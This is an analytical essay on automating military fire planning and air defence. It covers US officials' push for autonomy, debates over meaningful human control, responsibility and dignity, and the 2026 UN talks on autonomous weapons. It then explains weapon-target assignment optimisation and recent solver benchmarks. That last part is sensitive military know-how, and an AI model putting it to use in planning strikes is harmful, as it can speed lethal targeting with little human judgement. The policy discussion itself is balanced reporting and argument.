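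In August 2025, Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who headed the US Army's space and missile defence command, argued for more automation because drone swarms would soon be large enough to overwhelm current defences. Defense One reported his remarks in *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*. American forces were coping, but increasingly by using expensive missiles. Gainey wanted a system that tells threats apart, positively identifies them and then chooses the right interceptor or jammer by itself. "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he said. The phrase "act first, ask later" comes from the headline, while Gainey described a system that identifies threats before firing. He also thought it more important to give the mission more sensors, intelligence and people than to rely on autonomy alone. He was discussing defence against drones and missiles,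 not the choice of targets for artillery.

In October 2025 Major General Frank Lozano, who ran the Army's missile and space programmes, said that AI-enabled fire control, and "minimal manning" in some command posts, would be key to winning with both air defence and long-range fires. He wanted to reduce the number of soldiers and the mental load on those who remained. Defense One's *The Army wants AI to help man artillery and air defense units* also reports him saying that the Army was still waiting for the technology to catch up, and that meanwhile people could stay in the loop, though fewer of them and for less time. Language models could not yet reason spatially or follow events in real time well enough to produce a plan for a soldier. It was also difficult to bring commanders up to date when they had left the monitoring to AI.

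The judgement about language models is more than a year old. In June 2026 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) launched a set of AI agents called Agent Network. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the department's announcement, says the agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds, but do not select or strike targets by themselves. The Army also reports large staff savings from Maven, its main targeting software. Both programmes suggest that an army can save much of the time and staff Lozano had in mind while people still make the decisions.

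Keeping commanders up to date may become harder as the software improves. An officer who has followed a battle for six hours knows why the staff put the farmhouse fourth on the target list. If software tracks the battle instead and he joins only to approve the list, he must learn the reason in the same seconds he has to decide.

### An enemy who delegates first

The argument from competition has the most support at the top of the Pentagon. The Department of War's AI strategy (2026), which Hegseth signed in January, describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". It tells the department to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" (alignment is how closely an AI system does what people intend). Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of public release. He also set up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. One of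 the strategy's projects, Agent Network, had a remit "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described two cases in a March 2026 podcast. In one, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator may be unable to tell what he is shooting at. In the other, a laser shoots down drones over a base where soldiers are asleep. Michael said the department was working out different levels of autonomy for different levels of risk, and he considered the missile case low risk because the engagement happens in space.

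Both examples are defensive and closely fit the argument from narrowness, so they give no reason to automate a fire plan. But Michael wanted much broader permission. By his account, Anthropic offered exceptions for the missile and for a drone swarm, and he refused them because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reported that Anthropic disputed parts of his version and said current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Michael's point about prediction is partly right, since a list of exceptions will always lag behind events. But it also weakens his position, because nobody can test a weapon for uses they haven't foreseen.

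There is little evidence that an enemy has already delegated its fire plans to machines. Michael spoke of rivals like China that could give their machines more autonomy. RUSI's *The Evolution of Russia’s Precision Strike* finds that Russia now routinely uses precision weapons against guns and has become better at finding small, moving targets, but it emphasises reconnaissance personnel with long combat experience. An advocate can answer that proof may come only after a battle has been lost. Even so, the threat of a faster enemy is a reason to save time where that is easiest, which in counterfire is mostly in validation, clearance and transmission.

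Some critics accept that machines are getting faster than people but draw the opposite conclusion. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, they warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The Army has begun to build the organisation the advocates want. On 1 October 2026, a day after Hegseth announced a joint command for autonomous warfare, the acting Army secretary ordered the creation of the Army's own, the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. Scanlon (2026), in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*, noted that the order did not say who would lead it or where it would be based. Twelve days later the Army said that a three-star general would lead it. Lawrence (2026), in *Three-star will head Army’s new autonomy command*, reported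 that its early tasks include "autonomous fires" units for the corps, the level above the division. General Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, wants autonomy in "all warfighting functions".

An autonomous fires unit could be a set of launchers that drive themselves while officers choose the targets, or it could include software that chooses them. The announcement, as Lawrence reports it, leaves this open. LaNeve's remarks on the Army's new command software, in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*, suggest the more cautious reading, in which officers choose the targets. He said that command is still about a commander who understands the fight and acts on it, and that the software should bring understanding and action closer together.

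### Moving judgement into the design

If an officer has fifteen seconds for each gun, his approval may not be worth much. *Designing Lethal Decisions* (Santoro, 2026), an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues more generally that human overrides are least reliable where people most want them. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, thinks people correct a machine's errors reasonably well where the stakes are low, as in traffic management, because the errors are visible and somebody can reverse the decision. In combat, time is short and a strike is final. The operator has no more information than the system and can process less of it, often while tired or under stress.

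Santoro disputes the usual view that only a person can read the context around a possible target. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers who see one must judge whether the way it is moving is normal for the area. He argues that if such cues are regular enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model. Otherwise, he says, the person is relying on intuition under stress, which is a poor basis for deciding whether to kill someone. He also sees no reason to expect a single hurried operator to do better in a situation too unusual for a model trained on a great deal of data.

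Any rule for firing on vans must also balance two errors, sparing a real attacker and killing a harmless driver. Santoro wants the armed forces to set that balance beforehand, so that it does not vary with whoever is on duty. Instead of approving individual shots, operators would watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a drift in what it attacks, and step in if they saw any. When something goes wrong, military justice would apply its existing distinctions between mistake, negligence and intent to engineers, buyers and senior leaders as well as soldiers. He considers this arrangement compatible with Directive 3000.09, which does not specify at what point people must exercise their judgement.

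The philosopher Davidovic (2022) had made part of this argument four years earlier, in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* She points to Aegis, a naval air defence system whose commander chooses a degree of automation for each kind of threat and so controls engagements without approving each one. She also explains how testing can make an operator's approval meaningless. If operators keep rejecting correct targets during tests, for example because something nearby looks like a school bus, the developers change the display until the operators accept those targets.

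Davidovic considers whether to keep a person in the loop a mostly empirical question. She thinks the military should keep one if that makes the weapon safer, but she doubts there is a separate moral reason to add one if the weapon works as well without. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that human approval of the final strike comes too late, because algorithms have already shaped the choice.

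Santoro and Davidovic argue from examples and report no experiments. Any estimate of how much a human approver misses has to come from research into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

### From interception to a plan made over days

Interception already works much as Santoro recommends, since people make nearly all the decisions before a shell arrives. Advocates of wider autonomy sometimes cite the long record of interception systems as a precedent. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, replies that the new problem is the use of modern AI in many more settings than those older, bounded systems covered.

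Santoro's argument depends on the stakes being high and time being short at once, but fire planners often have time. The brigade at the river has two days, in which the staff can send a drone back to the farmhouse, question the scouts on the far bank and consult a lawyer. A reviewer can therefore learn things that are missing from the software's data, and can correct a mistake before anyone fires. The stakes are as high as in any emergency, but these are the conditions under which Santoro himself expects oversight to work.

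It is also hard to say what designing the judgement beforehand would mean for a fire plan. A C-RAM gun can keep its settings for weeks, but a system for the river crossing would need the commander's guidance on the bridge, the ammunition and the clinic. She can give that guidance only after she has received and considered her orders, so entering it into the software is part of planning the battle. The Lieber Institute's second article on counterfire calls for software in which each level of command can enter its guidance for each phase of an operation. It also cites the Pentagon's law of war manual, which lists reviewing approved targets at reasonable intervals, and when new information arrives, as a possible precaution. Both practices put people's judgement into the system, but people would have to exercise it repeatedly during the operation.

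Santoro's answer about novelty is weaker here too. He compares a model with one operator under pressure, but a whole staff works on a plan. And if a situation is new, the people who wrote the rules a year earlier did not foresee it either. Watching the system for drift would not help much, because drift shows up only over many engagements, and the brigade's plan has five targets and is carried out once. A corps that strikes hundreds of targets a day could detect a pattern, but only after carrying out some of the wrong strikes.

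The argument does apply to changes made during the battle. When the drone finds three howitzers in the schoolyard at 05:50, an officer has minutes to decide and may know only what is on his screen. Rules set the evening before would help him. For example, a rule could forbid firing near a school unless a second sensor confirms the target, and then allow only guided rounds. Software could apply such rules more consistently than a tired staff.

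That is still not a reason to remove the officer. If he can only refuse strikes that the software proposes, his refusal cannot directly cause an unlawful attack on the school, however poor his judgement is, though it can leave the howitzers free to shell the boats. When a mortar bomb is incoming, a mistaken refusal may kill the people the gun is there to protect without saving anyone else. Refusing a strike on the schoolyard might save a family there, so the commander could reasonably decide beforehand to spare the howitzers in doubtful cases. A human veto is one way to carry out that decision, provided that the designers do not use it as an excuse for software that proposes bad strikes.

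## The case for human control over every use of force

An officer's power to veto a strike on a schoolyard means little unless he can judge the strike before it happens. Some researchers think air defence operators lost this ability decades ago and that armed forces have grown used to the loss. They believe interception was the first task in which militaries delegated too much to machines, so it is a poor model for automating anything else. Other supporters of human control have few objections to a gun that shoots down shells. They think the limits on automation should depend on the target rather than on whether the task is interception or planning, so that a machine might attack a missile or even a tank by itself, but never a person.

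### Meaningful human control

Both groups rely on the phrase *meaningful human control*. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, introduced it in 2013, and it has become central to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, explain that Article 36 meant the phrase to open a discussion about what control should involve. Governments still interpret it differently.

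Article 36 did set a minimum. A machine that applies force without any human control is unacceptable, and so is a person who presses a fire button because a computer tells him to, without understanding what is going on. Later publications by research institutes and campaigners describe three ways of exercising control:

- through design, for example by limiting the types of target a weapon can attack
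- through the conditions of use, such as where and for how long the weapon operates
- through decisions during use, by an operator who understands the weapon and can switch it off

These publications do not specify how much weight to give limits set beforehand and how much to give the operator's actions at the moment of firing. That weighting is decisive for a C-RAM gun, because its design and site limit it very tightly while its operator does little when it fires. If limits set beforehand count in full, the gun is under meaningful human control. Some people hold instead that a human must deliberate about the target before every attack, a standard that a gun with ten seconds to act could hardly meet.

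### How air defence changed the operator's job

The international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that human control matters most while a weapon is being used, and that air defence has eroded it. In the Second World War, naval gunners kept enemy aircraft in their sights by hand, while the gunsight corrected for the aircraft's movement. Supersonic aircraft and guided missiles then shortened the time to react. Designers automated tracking, then the sorting of threats, and finally the engagement itself, leaving the operator to supervise the weapon instead of aiming it. Because this happened through many small upgrades, no government ever had to decide openly how little a person should do.

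Bode and Watts support this with a catalogue of 28 air defence systems from around the world and a study of five accidents. The catalogue, compiled from public sources, notes what each system can do automatically. In the accidents, such systems mistakenly shot down three airliners and two allied military jets. Bode and Watts chose accidents partly because far more is known about what operators did in them than about what operators do in ordinary service.

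They call human control "meaningless" in two senses. First, the operator cannot deliberate because the system is too fast and complex and his tasks are too demanding. Second, after decades of small delegations, the term "human control" refers to less than it used to. Better training might help with the first problem, but it would not restore the older standard.

Bode and Watts describe the operator's role using a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which runs from people deliberating about each target to machines attacking alone. At one level in between, the operator must approve a target that a program has chosen, and at another he has a limited time to veto it. Bode and Watts argue that approval and veto are nearly equivalent under fire, because an operator with a few seconds can do little except let the engagement continue. They therefore class both as "on the loop", although most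 military writers would class approval as "in the loop". The two still differ if the sergeant at the C-RAM screen is distracted, because a gun that needs his approval won't fire, while one that he can only veto will.

According to Bode and Watts, this small role for the operator has become a norm, meaning a shared sense within some group of what is appropriate. At least 89 militaries use air defence systems, and although no government announced the norm, states have treated the operator's reduced role as acceptable by operating and upgrading the automated ones. Diplomats could then write "meaningful human control" into a treaty after practice had already defined it as a person at a console. Since 1987, for example, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before certain missile defences fire. John Hawley, who worked on the Patriot system, said that in practice this need not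 mean much more than "a warm body" at the controls.

The accidents are good evidence that an operator can be in control in name only, but not of how often this happens, because Bode and Watts picked cases in which something had gone wrong. All five involved aircraft, which are much harder to identify than shells. The operators did not always defer to the machine, and in one case the crew disregarded correct readings from their own instruments.

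The claim about a norm is harder to establish. States may have accepted a weak role for the operator only because they had no choice when intercepting missiles, and in that case their acceptance does not extend to attacks they plan for days. The claim would be stronger if the same weak role spread to uses where states do have a choice, and there are some signs of this. The American exemption for local defence now covers uncrewed craft, and advocates of wider autonomy cite the record of interception as a precedent. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes the law of war, has also warned that states are loosening the limits on where, and against what, they may use autonomous weapons.

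Bode and Watts want a pause in further automation and a treaty that sets three minimum conditions for every weapon. The operator must understand how the system chooses targets and what its weaknesses are, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the system's choice, for example by checking it against other sources. The operator must also be able to stop the attack.

A C-RAM crew can meet most of these conditions. Training can teach them the system's weaknesses, and they need to know very little about the situation. Questioning the machine is harder, because the infrared camera on the current gun gives them a separate look for only a few seconds, and a rule that required a longer check would endanger the people under the shell. The officers who approve the first version of the river-crossing plan can meet all three conditions, provided that they can see the reports behind the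 software's proposals.

### Who answers for a machine's choice

Many campaigners argue that without human control nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a weapon does. In its *Statement on Box V* at the UN talks in March 2026, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, said that responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of the argument in 2007. He argued that killing in war is permissible only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths. Suppose an autonomous weapon wrongly attacks a group of civilians. The programmers did not choose the target and may have warned that the weapon could make mistakes. The commander did not choose the target either and could not have predicted it. Punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that if it is unfair to blame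 any of them, armies should not use the weapon.

Critics reply that the commander accepted the risk when she switched the weapon on. An officer who orders unguided fire knows that some shells will land wide, and she answers for taking that risk even though she did not choose where they fell. The law of war likewise puts duties on states and individuals, not on machines. A second reply is that if a machine killed fewer bystanders than people do, insisting on human control for the sake of accountability would lead to more bystander deaths.

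The first reply succeeds where the commander could foresee the kind of mistake that occurred. She usually can with a C-RAM gun, but the reply weakens as the machine makes a wider range of choices. Suppose software had rearranged the brigade's targets overnight and shelled the school. She could answer for trusting the system, but so could the officials who bought it and the engineers who tested it, and each could plausibly blame another.

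Bode and Watts find that individual operators at the bottom of the chain of command often take the blame for failures in how others designed and ran the system. A rule that merely put a person at the console would therefore provide someone to punish without giving him any real say. The responsibility argument supports either control that works or a senior officer who openly answers for the machine, but not hurried approval.

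This argument also applies to interception. Destroying a shell in the air wrongs nobody, but the gun may hit a friendly aircraft, its own rounds may fall on a house, or the system may not fire at a rocket because it wrongly calculates that the rocket will land in a field. Somebody should answer for each of these mistakes. That person is usually easy to identify, because the possible mistakes are few and the people who tested the gun, sited it and set its mode knew about them.

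### Killing people on the strength of data

The argument from dignity would hold even if machines never made a mistake. In a 2023 joint appeal, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the Red Cross called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that we must not cross" (quoted in *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*). A Red Cross expert said such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", according to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

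The argument is roughly that taking a life is so serious that someone should recognise the victim as a human being and judge that there is sufficient reason to kill him. A machine compares sensor readings with a pattern and does neither. Killing people this way therefore wrongs them, even if they are enemy soldiers whom an army may lawfully attack. The Red Cross thinks the machine's users lose something too, because they no longer act as moral agents when they kill.

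The most awkward objection to the dignity argument concerns artillery itself. Gunners fire at a grid reference, and a splinter whose path nobody chose can kill a soldier in a trench without the crew ever learning that he existed. If such a death is compatible with his dignity, it is hard to see why letting software select the target would violate it. Critics can also say that people under fire care more about surviving than about who picked the target, so respect for them could favour whichever method kills fewer people by mistake.

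Defenders of the argument can answer that the decision to attack matters, not the path of the splinter. The commander at the river orders fire on the trenches because the men in them would otherwise shoot at the boats, and she can call it off if they start to surrender. Software could follow the same rule, but it would never have regarded the men's deaths as a loss. Whether that is wrong in itself depends on whether the morality of a killing rests partly on how someone decided to do it, and no weapons test can settle that question.

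If the answer works, it also counts against much human targeting. An officer who approves 40 targets in ten minutes from a machine's list has not recognised anyone as a human being either. Meeting the standard set by the dignity argument therefore takes time and attention, which a person in the loop may not have.

This argument concerns human dignity, so it applies only to attacks that may kill people. Those include firing at crewed aircraft and nearly everything in a fire plan, but not shooting down a shell.

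### Proposed bans and duties

Most supporters of a treaty would leave C-RAM alone. The ICRC (2026) said it aims to ban only the most unacceptable autonomous weapons, not all of them. In a 2020 explanation cited by Bode and Watts, the campaign said it was not troubled by Iron Dome and Phalanx because they work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, target munitions rather than people, and allow a human to override them. Bode and Watts object that the override often fails in practice, but the other two reasons are probably enough to justify automating the interception of shells.

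In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross asked for two additions to a draft UN text. One would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. The other would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to attacking *military objectives by nature*, meaning things that are military in themselves, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects are military objectives only because of their use, purpose or location. A civilian bus carrying troops, for example, may be carrying ordinary passengers again by the time the weapon strikes.

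The ICRC's reasons for proposing a ban on autonomous weapons that target people are mostly practical and legal, so they don't depend on the dignity argument. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not seriously risk hitting civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expected the weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

Applied to the river crossing, the two additions would have roughly these results:

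| Target | Could a machine select and attack it by itself? |
|---|---|
| Incoming shell | Yes, it is military by nature and carries nobody |
| Howitzers behind the wood | Yes in principle, although the guns have crews |
| Tank company | Yes in principle, although the tanks have crews |
| Observation post on the ridge | No, if the machine looks for the observers or for a place that is military only by use |
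| Infantry in the trenches | No, the targets are people |
| Command post in the farmhouse | No, a farmhouse is military only by use |

The Red Cross position would therefore let machines choose some targets in a fire plan but not others. They could choose howitzers and tanks, which people choose under present American practice. The position also gives up part of the dignity argument, since a machine that destroys a tank usually kills the crew. A howitzer in a schoolyard is still military by nature, so other rules would have to protect the school.

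As the ICRC described it, the draft UN text would forbid the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It would also require human judgement and control, with specific measures to achieve them. It called for tests in realistic and varied conditions, and for systems that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. But it did not ban targeting people, and its drafters had dropped the December 2025 version's restriction to military objectives by nature.

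Stop Killer Robots also wants to ban weapons that target people. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the group worried that the talks had come to focus so heavily on compliance with existing law that governments were playing down human control as an aim in itself.

How rules on autonomous weapons apply to fire planning depends heavily on what counts as a weapon. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. This definition could cover planning software and automated guns taken together, while the American directive leaves their status in doubt. It would probably not cover software that proposes targets for an officer to approve, even if the officer barely checks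 them.

### The talks in Geneva and New York

These drafts came from a group of government experts that meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts certain weapons. In 2023 the parties told the group to draw up the elements of an instrument by consensus, but did not decide whether it would be binding. The group had until the end of 2026 and adopted its final report in early September, according to a UN transcript.

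Governments still disagreed about what they had accepted. According to a second UN transcript, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control over a weapon. It also said the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty. On this reading, the control provisions would not affect a C-RAM gun and might have little effect on a machine-run fire plan.

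The parties then met in November to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and that diplomats also named Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel among those resisting binding rules. France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding parts.

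Because the convention works by consensus, any one of these states could block a treaty. Early on 21 November the parties settled for a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Jurist reported that the conference's Swiss president defended this as a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

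No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly in New York, which votes by majority. But its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding, and they have produced reports and discussions but no rules. Its disarmament committee approved the first one in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, according to the UN record. Support was almost unchanged three years later, judging by the title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The 2024 resolution led to talks in New York that were open to every state. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it in the full Assembly, but China, India, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine were among those abstaining, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024).

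Supporters of a treaty have one way around the veto. Stop Killer Robots pointed out that any party may propose a new protocol in writing, and that if at least 65 parties agree, a negotiating conference open to all states must follow. By August 2026, 66 parties, a bare majority, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, though some might prefer to wait for the Geneva talks to finish in 2028. Such a protocol would bind only the states that joined it, and Russia and the United States would probably stay out.

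## Whether a fire plan is too hard to compute

There is a mathematical reason to doubt an assumption behind the dispute over rules, that a machine could run a fire plan if people let it. The simplest part of the planner's job, deciding which weapon to fire at which target, belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. Some engineers once concluded that computers could not find the best answer in time.

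Computers now solve very large versions of this problem in seconds. A full fire plan is harder, but mostly because the planner knows too little about the enemy and because somebody has to state the plan's aims precisely enough for a computer to use.

### Dividing weapons among targets

Weapon-target assignment is the problem of dividing weapons among targets so that the least total target value is expected to survive. Most research on it concerns missile defence, where the targets are incoming missiles, but the same formula fits guns firing at howitzers. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, state the quantity to minimise as follows:

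Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Vⱼ is the value of target j, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that weapon i destroys it. The planner chooses xᵢⱼ, which is 1 if weapon i fires at target j and 0 otherwise. Each weapon fires at exactly one target. The product Π multiplies the chances that each weapon fired at a target fails to destroy it, which gives the chance that the target survives. Multiplying that chance by the target's value and adding up the results for all targets gives the total value expected to survive.

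Suppose a planner has three weapons and two targets, worth 10 and 6, and every weapon has a 0.7 chance of destroying either target. One shot leaves a target with a 0.3 chance of surviving, and two shots leave it with 0.09. There are four ways to divide the weapons:

| Weapons on first target | Weapons on second target | Value left if the second is worth 6 | Value left if the second is worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
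| 3 | 0 | 6.27 | 12.27 |
| 2 | 1 | **2.70** | 4.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.54 | **4.08** |
| 0 | 3 | 10.16 | 10.32 |

With the original values, the best plan fires two weapons at the first target and one at the second, which leaves 10 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.7. If somebody values the second target at 12 instead of 6, the best plan fires one weapon at the first and two at the second, even though the weapons and the enemy are the same. A computer can find the best split for any values it receives, but no sensor can measure what the values should be.

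In this example, a simple rule finds the best split without comparing them all. The planner assigns each weapon in turn to the target where it removes the most expected value. The first weapon goes to the first target, where it removes 7 instead of 4.2. The second weapon goes to the second target, because another shot at the first would remove only 2.1. The third weapon would remove 2.1 at the first target or 1.26 at the second, so it goes to the first. Hosein and Athans (1990), in *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I*, extended an earlier proof that this rule always gives the best plan if each extra weapon on a target adds less than the one before and all weapons are equally good against that target. Eighteen howitzers of one type, firing from about the same distance, nearly meet the second condition.

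### Why the problem counts as hard

The rule can fail when the weapons differ. Suppose there are two targets worth 64 each and five weapons. Two strong weapons each cut a target's chance of survival to one in 8, and three weaker ones each cut it to one in 4. The rule puts one strong weapon on each target and then divides the weaker ones between them, which leaves an expected surviving value of 2.5. The best plan puts both strong weapons on one target and all three weaker ones on the other. Each target then has a one in 64 chance of surviving, so the expected surviving value is 2.

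To find this plan, the planner has to divide the numbers 8, 8, 4, 4 and 4 into two groups with the same product. That is easy with five numbers, but each added number doubles the possible groupings, and with several hundred different weapons there are too many for any computer to check one by one. *Weapon-target assignment problem*, a short online proof, uses this connection to turn every subset product problem into a choice of weapons against two equally valuable targets. A subset product problem is to decide whether some of a given set of whole numbers multiply to a given number. A fast method for all assignment problems would therefore also solve all subset product problems quickly.

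The subset product problem is NP-complete. This means that anyone can quickly check a proposed solution, and that every other problem with quickly checkable solutions can be rewritten as this one. Thousands of problems in scheduling, routing and logic are also NP-complete. A fast method for any of them would lead to fast methods for all of them, but nobody has found one or proved that none exists. Strictly, the label applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether some assignment leaves a value of 2 or less.

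Lloyd and Witsenhausen first proved in 1986 that weapon-target assignment is NP-complete. According to the explainer *Missile Defense is NP-Complete*, they started from a different problem, three-dimensional matching. Given three groups and a list of permitted trios, each with one member from each group, the task is to decide whether one can choose trios from the list so that everybody is in exactly one chosen trio.

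Four years later Hosein and Athans considered a related problem, in which the defender tries to save cities and bases and destroying missiles has no value in itself. They wrote that its properties, including NP-completeness, "rule out any hope of obtaining efficient optimal algorithms". They also took the 1986 proof to mean that any exact method must take exponential time, which the proof does not establish. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a well-known NP-complete logic problem needs exponential time. The software Lean checked the proof. The refutation removes a common basis for claims like Hosein and Athans's, but it leaves open whether NP-complete problems have fast methods. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that the statement checked in Lean correctly expresses the result, with a weaker bound that still contradicts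 the hypothesis. He also calculated that the new algorithm still searches exhaustively on any input that fits in a computer's memory, so it makes no practical difference to planners.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, which a planner seldom has to solve. The weapons may be nearly identical, or most may be out of range of most targets, which leaves fewer combinations to consider. A planner can also accept a plan slightly worse than the best, especially since the hit chances are only estimates. Engineers working on the American missile shield of the 1980s did this. *Algorithm Suite for SDI MidCourse Weapons Allocation* (1987), from Bell Labs, cites NP-completeness as the reason for using heuristics, rules that usually find a good answer but don't guarantee the best one.

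### What solvers can now do

Exact methods have since become much better. In *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) solved problems with 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop. They found exact answers in seconds to problems that previously took hours.

Pytlak and colleagues built on this method and explain how it works. A computer that works directly with the formula needs at least tens of minutes for 200 weapons and 200 targets. The newer method considers packages instead of single weapons. A package is a set of weapons to fire at one target, and the computer must choose one package per target so that no weapon appears twice. At first this looks worse, because 400 weapons can form 2⁴⁰⁰ − 1 different packages, a number with 121 digits. But the computer never lists them all. It goes through these steps:

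1. It starts with a few plausible packages for each target.
2. It finds the best combination of them, temporarily allowing fractions, such as half of one package and half of another.
3. From that answer it calculates a price for each weapon, which reflects how much good the weapon could do elsewhere.
4. For each target, it looks for a new package that does more good than its weapons cost at those prices, and adds any it finds to the list.
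5. When no such package is left, it removes the remaining fractions by trying out the alternatives.

With 400 weapons and 400 targets, the computer needed only 418 packages and took 0.54 seconds on an ordinary, several-year-old desktop with an Intel i7-9700 processor. Two other methods that Pytlak and colleagues tried gave answers within 0.005 per cent of this one. The fast method rounds in a way that can miss the best plan, but a gap that small would not matter to a gunner.

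The tests on larger problems show that the difficulty has not disappeared:

| Targets | Weapons | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 0.54 seconds |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 22 seconds |
| 5,000 | 7,500 | 19 minutes |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 3 minutes |

Adding 2,500 weapons to the problem with 5,000 targets made it take 54 times as long to solve, because a surplus of weapons allows many more useful packages. The size of a problem therefore doesn't reliably predict how long it will take to solve. But even a corps would rarely have to assign thousands of weapons to thousands of targets at once, and the brigade at the river has 18 howitzers and five targets.

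*A transformer-based reinforcement learning approach for scalable weapon target assignment* (2025) describes another approach, a machine-learning model that outperformed selected exact and heuristic algorithms. Because exact methods have become so fast, machine learning may be more useful for problems that unfold over time.

### Firing in stages

The basic formula assumes that all weapons fire at once. A planner who has time to fire some, see what survived and fire again can avoid wasting shots on destroyed targets. In the three-weapon example, firing one weapon at each target and then aiming the third at the more valuable survivor reduces the expected value of the surviving targets from 2.7 to about 1.8.

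Planning every stage perfectly in advance is much harder than planning one salvo. To choose the first shots, the planner has to work out the best result achievable from every possible set of surviving targets, and 400 targets have 2⁴⁰⁰ such sets. Pytlak and colleagues avoid this calculation with software that plans all the remaining stages as if their outcomes were already known, carries out only the first, checks which targets survived, and plans again. A human staff that revises its plan after each report does something similar.

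They tested this with three stages, simulating each case 200 times under four different assumptions about how the hit chances change between stages:

| Weapons | Targets | Value left after one salvo | Value left after three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 2,458 | 1,269 to 1,332 |
| 200 | 100 | 63 | 0 |
| 100 | 200 | 4,884 | 4,694 to 4,762 |
| 20 | 80 | 3,492 | 3,478 to 3,531 |

With equal numbers of weapons and targets, replanning roughly halved the total value of the surviving targets compared with a single salvo, and the computing for all three stages took under four seconds. About 40 targets survived in both cases, but those left after replanning were less valuable. Replanning helped little or not at all when targets greatly outnumbered weapons. A sensible planner then rarely fires twice at the same target, so checking the results between shots saves few weapons.

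The tests were easier than a battle in several ways. Pytlak and colleagues say they studied the problem partly because new targets appear at random, but none appeared in their tests after the first stage. Checks on which targets had survived used no resources and were always correct, whereas in battle they take up drones and can be wrong. The tests also always allowed time for three stages, which a C-RAM gun with ten seconds may not have. Pytlak and colleagues say that finding an effective method for a version with real uncertainty is still an open problem.

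The main alternative, approximate dynamic programming, accounts for uncertainty more fully. The computer plays through many simulated battles and learns to estimate how good any position is, so it does not have to work through every possible future. Pytlak and colleagues say that this takes several hours for problems with up to 60 weapons and 60 targets, but that figure makes the approach look slower than it is. It comes from *Missile Defense and Interceptor Allocation by Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, which Bertsekas, Homer and colleagues published in 2000. They used prototype code that they had made no real attempt to speed up, and they warned that comparing running times was not particularly meaningful. Their problem was also harder, because the defender had to decide how many interceptors to keep for later attacks. Most of the running time went on training, which an army could do before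 the battle.

The resulting plans varied in quality. A handwritten rule sometimes beat the trained programs of Bertsekas and colleagues, which were sensitive to their settings. *An approximate dynamic programming approach for comparing firing policies* (Summers, Robbins and Lunday, 2020) had better results in simulated air defence, where its method outperformed the American policy of firing two interceptors at every missile.

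### Timing, airspace and ammunition

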